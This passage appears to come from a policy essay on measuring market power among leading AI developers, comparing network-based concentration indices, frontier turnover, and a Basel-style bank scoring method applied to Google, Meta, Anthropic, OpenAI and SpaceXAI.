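Cen and colleagues mapped who deals with whom instead of defining a market. They used software to search for news and company announcements about 36 AI model providers, then used a language model to extract relationships such as investments, partnerships and supply deals. After cleaning, the data contain 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links from November 2022 to October 2026.

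The paper then calculates an HHI from each company's share of the relationships. On the usual 10,000-point scale, it is about 200 overall, 540 for compute and hardware, and 360 for models. These figures are not comparable with the agencies' 1,800 threshold, because a multi-billion-dollar investment and a small software deal count equally. The paper expects that weighting by revenue would raise the index.

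Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but only two of their three measures show this. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, has trended upward, as has the share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies. The number of equal-sized companies implied by the HHI has also risen, which means that concentration has fallen by that measure. These trends can occur together. For example, if ten equal companies become 20 large ones with 4.5 percent each and 180 tiny ones sharing the rest, the HHI falls from 1,000 to about 400, while the top tenth's share rises from 10 to 90 percent.

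The ranking of the five developers in this data depends on the statistic. Google has the most relationships, but OpenAI ranks first on PageRank, which gives more credit for links to well-connected organisations. Google is second on PageRank, followed by Anthropic, Meta and xAI (SpaceXAI's former name). The five rank in the same order by compute at the end of 2025. Two unrelated rankings of five developers would match perfectly only once in 120 times, so the match is probably not a coincidence, though it may be only because large computing deals get a lot of press.

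The search was in English and found only what companies or journalists had published, so the data omit private deals. About 80 percent of the links appear in only one document. When the team checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one was wrong about whether a deal had been completed, and four could not be verified.

### How long a lead lasts

Model rankings go out of date much faster than revenue rankings. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the best model performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight. A model typically stays there for only a few months. The brief cites Mert Demirer and colleagues (2025), who found that established technology companies and specialist AI developers both lose their places this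 way.

Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that market share is weaker evidence of power in digital markets than in older ones, because customers can switch cheaply and use several services at once. DeepSeek and Grok both grew quickly against established rivals. On this view, even an accurate HHI of 4,200 for AI sales would not show that any company could raise prices.

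The turnover evidence is incomplete, however. The frontier includes cheap models as well as the most capable ones, so a developer can reach it by cutting the price of a middling product. The frontier covers only models that customers can buy and does not measure how many people use them, and the OECD says that market share data are hard to obtain. Leadership could also rotate among the same few companies for years, giving customers real alternatives while newcomers remained unable to enter the market.

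Customers may also become slower to switch developers. The OECD expects AI agents to become more deeply built into companies' systems, and warns that security concerns could raise the cost of switching. A few months at the top would then be worth more, because a developer would keep the customers it won in that time for longer.

### Scoring developers like banks

If the measures disagree, a regulator could average them, as bank regulators already do. The Basel Committee, which coordinates banking rules between countries, scores the world's largest banks to find those whose failure would damage the whole financial system. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders.

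For each indicator, regulators divide a bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 large banks. They average these shares and express the score in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 2 percent of the total in every category scores 200. Any bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, starting at 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets and rising in steps to as much as 3.5 percent. National supervisors can also add a bank below the cutoff to this group.

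The same method works for AI developers on five of the six measures. It does not work for model quality, because points on a capability index do not add up to a total that companies can hold shares of. The profit column uses 2025 operating profit, with losses and SpaceX set to zero. Setting SpaceX to zero matters little, because even its $8 billion of 2025 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would be less than 4 percent of the total. SpaceX's lobbying figure is missing and is also set to zero for now.

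| Developer | Profit | Revenue | Market value | Compute | Lobbying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 61% | 59% | 35% | 26% | 28% | 42% |
| Meta | 39% | 23% | 16% | 16% | 47% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 8% | 21% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 6% | 12% | 28% | 9% | 11% |
| SpaceXAI | 0% | 4% | 17% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

The bank cutoff of 130 is close to 133, the average score in a sample of 75 banks. The average for five developers is 20 percent. A 20 percent cutoff would impose extra duties on Google and Meta but exempt Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best models.

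### Changing the weights

Three of the five columns measure money, so equal weights give money 60 percent of the score. The next table uses other ways of scoring. The second row averages the three money measures first and then gives money, compute and lobbying a third each, which is closer to how the Basel Committee groups its indicators. The last row is meant to score only the AI business. It uses revenue and compute, counts all of Google's cloud revenue as AI sales, and assumes that Meta has no AI sales.

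| Weights | Google | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measures, equal | 42 | 28 | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Money, compute and lobbying, a third each | 35 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Compute half, the other four an eighth each | 36 | 24 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| Market value and compute, half each | 31 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| AI business only: revenue and compute, half each | 36 | 8 | 22 | 23 | 11 |

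Google is first in every row. Meta falls from second place to last, and OpenAI rises from fourth to second. Google's lead in the last row depends on the generous assumption about its cloud revenue. If its actual AI sales are below about $14 billion a quarter, Google drops to third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Missing data can matter as much as the weights. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, or about $31 million a quarter over a two-year election cycle. If that counted as SpaceXAI's political spending, the company's equal-weight score would rise from 6 to 20, moving it from last place to third, just behind Meta on 22. A fair version would also have to count other developers' election money. The Basel Committee faced a milder form of this problem when a few banks dominated payments and custody, and it capped the score any bank can get for being hard to replace.

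The compute estimates are also uncertain enough to change the ranking. If OpenAI's compute were at the top of Epoch AI's range and Anthropic's at the bottom, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic in the equal-weight score.

Some banks also lower their scores by shrinking the relevant activities just before the end of the year, when regulators take their measurements. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. A developer could lower its score in a similar way by delaying a compute contract until January.

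### What an average loses

In an average, a low score on one measure can cancel a high score on another. Suppose a developer held 90 percent of the group's compute, sold nothing, hired no lobbyists, and had no market value because a government owned it. Its equal-weight score would be 18 percent, below the cutoff and well below Meta's 28 percent. People who fear AI-enabled coups worry about a case close to this one.

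A rule could instead apply when any one share passes a threshold. At 25 percent, it would catch Google on every measure, Meta on profit and lobbying, and OpenAI on compute, but it would miss Anthropic, whose largest share is 21 percent. At 20 percent, it would catch Anthropic because of its share price, which has little to do with the quality of its models. Neither rule uses model quality, which makes Anthropic and OpenAI stand out, so a regulator would have to test the models separately.

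Kim and colleagues proposed an AI Power Disparity Index that would list, for each pair of actors, the four parts of power that Dahl distinguished and what each side loses when that power is used. Panels of experts would choose the indicators through several rounds of surveys, seeing a summary of the group's answers after each round.

This would keep the information lost in an average, but it would require 336 entries. Five developers, a government, universities and the public make eight actors with 56 one-way relationships between them, and each relationship needs six entries. Kim and colleagues have carried out the first of the ten steps in a standard handbook on building such indices, and there are no scores yet. Their panel would include people from technology companies, who know the industry best and have the most to gain from choosing indicators that make their companies look good.

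Some readings are already available for the six indices on Aoki's dashboard. For entry, the OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Innovation looks strong, since prices adjusted for quality fell nearly 80 percent over the same period. Market mobility also looks high, because models stay on the economic frontier for only a few months. Access to strategic inputs looks much worse, because five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI chips. The index of market power would be close to guesswork, since Anthropic's markup could be 1 or 4, and good figures on switching are scarce.

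Most of these readings describe the industry, not any one company. A competition authority could conclude from them that AI is an open market with a bottleneck in chips, which is useful and probably correct. But the readings would hardly change if one developer doubled the compute it used for internal research and stopped selling its best model.
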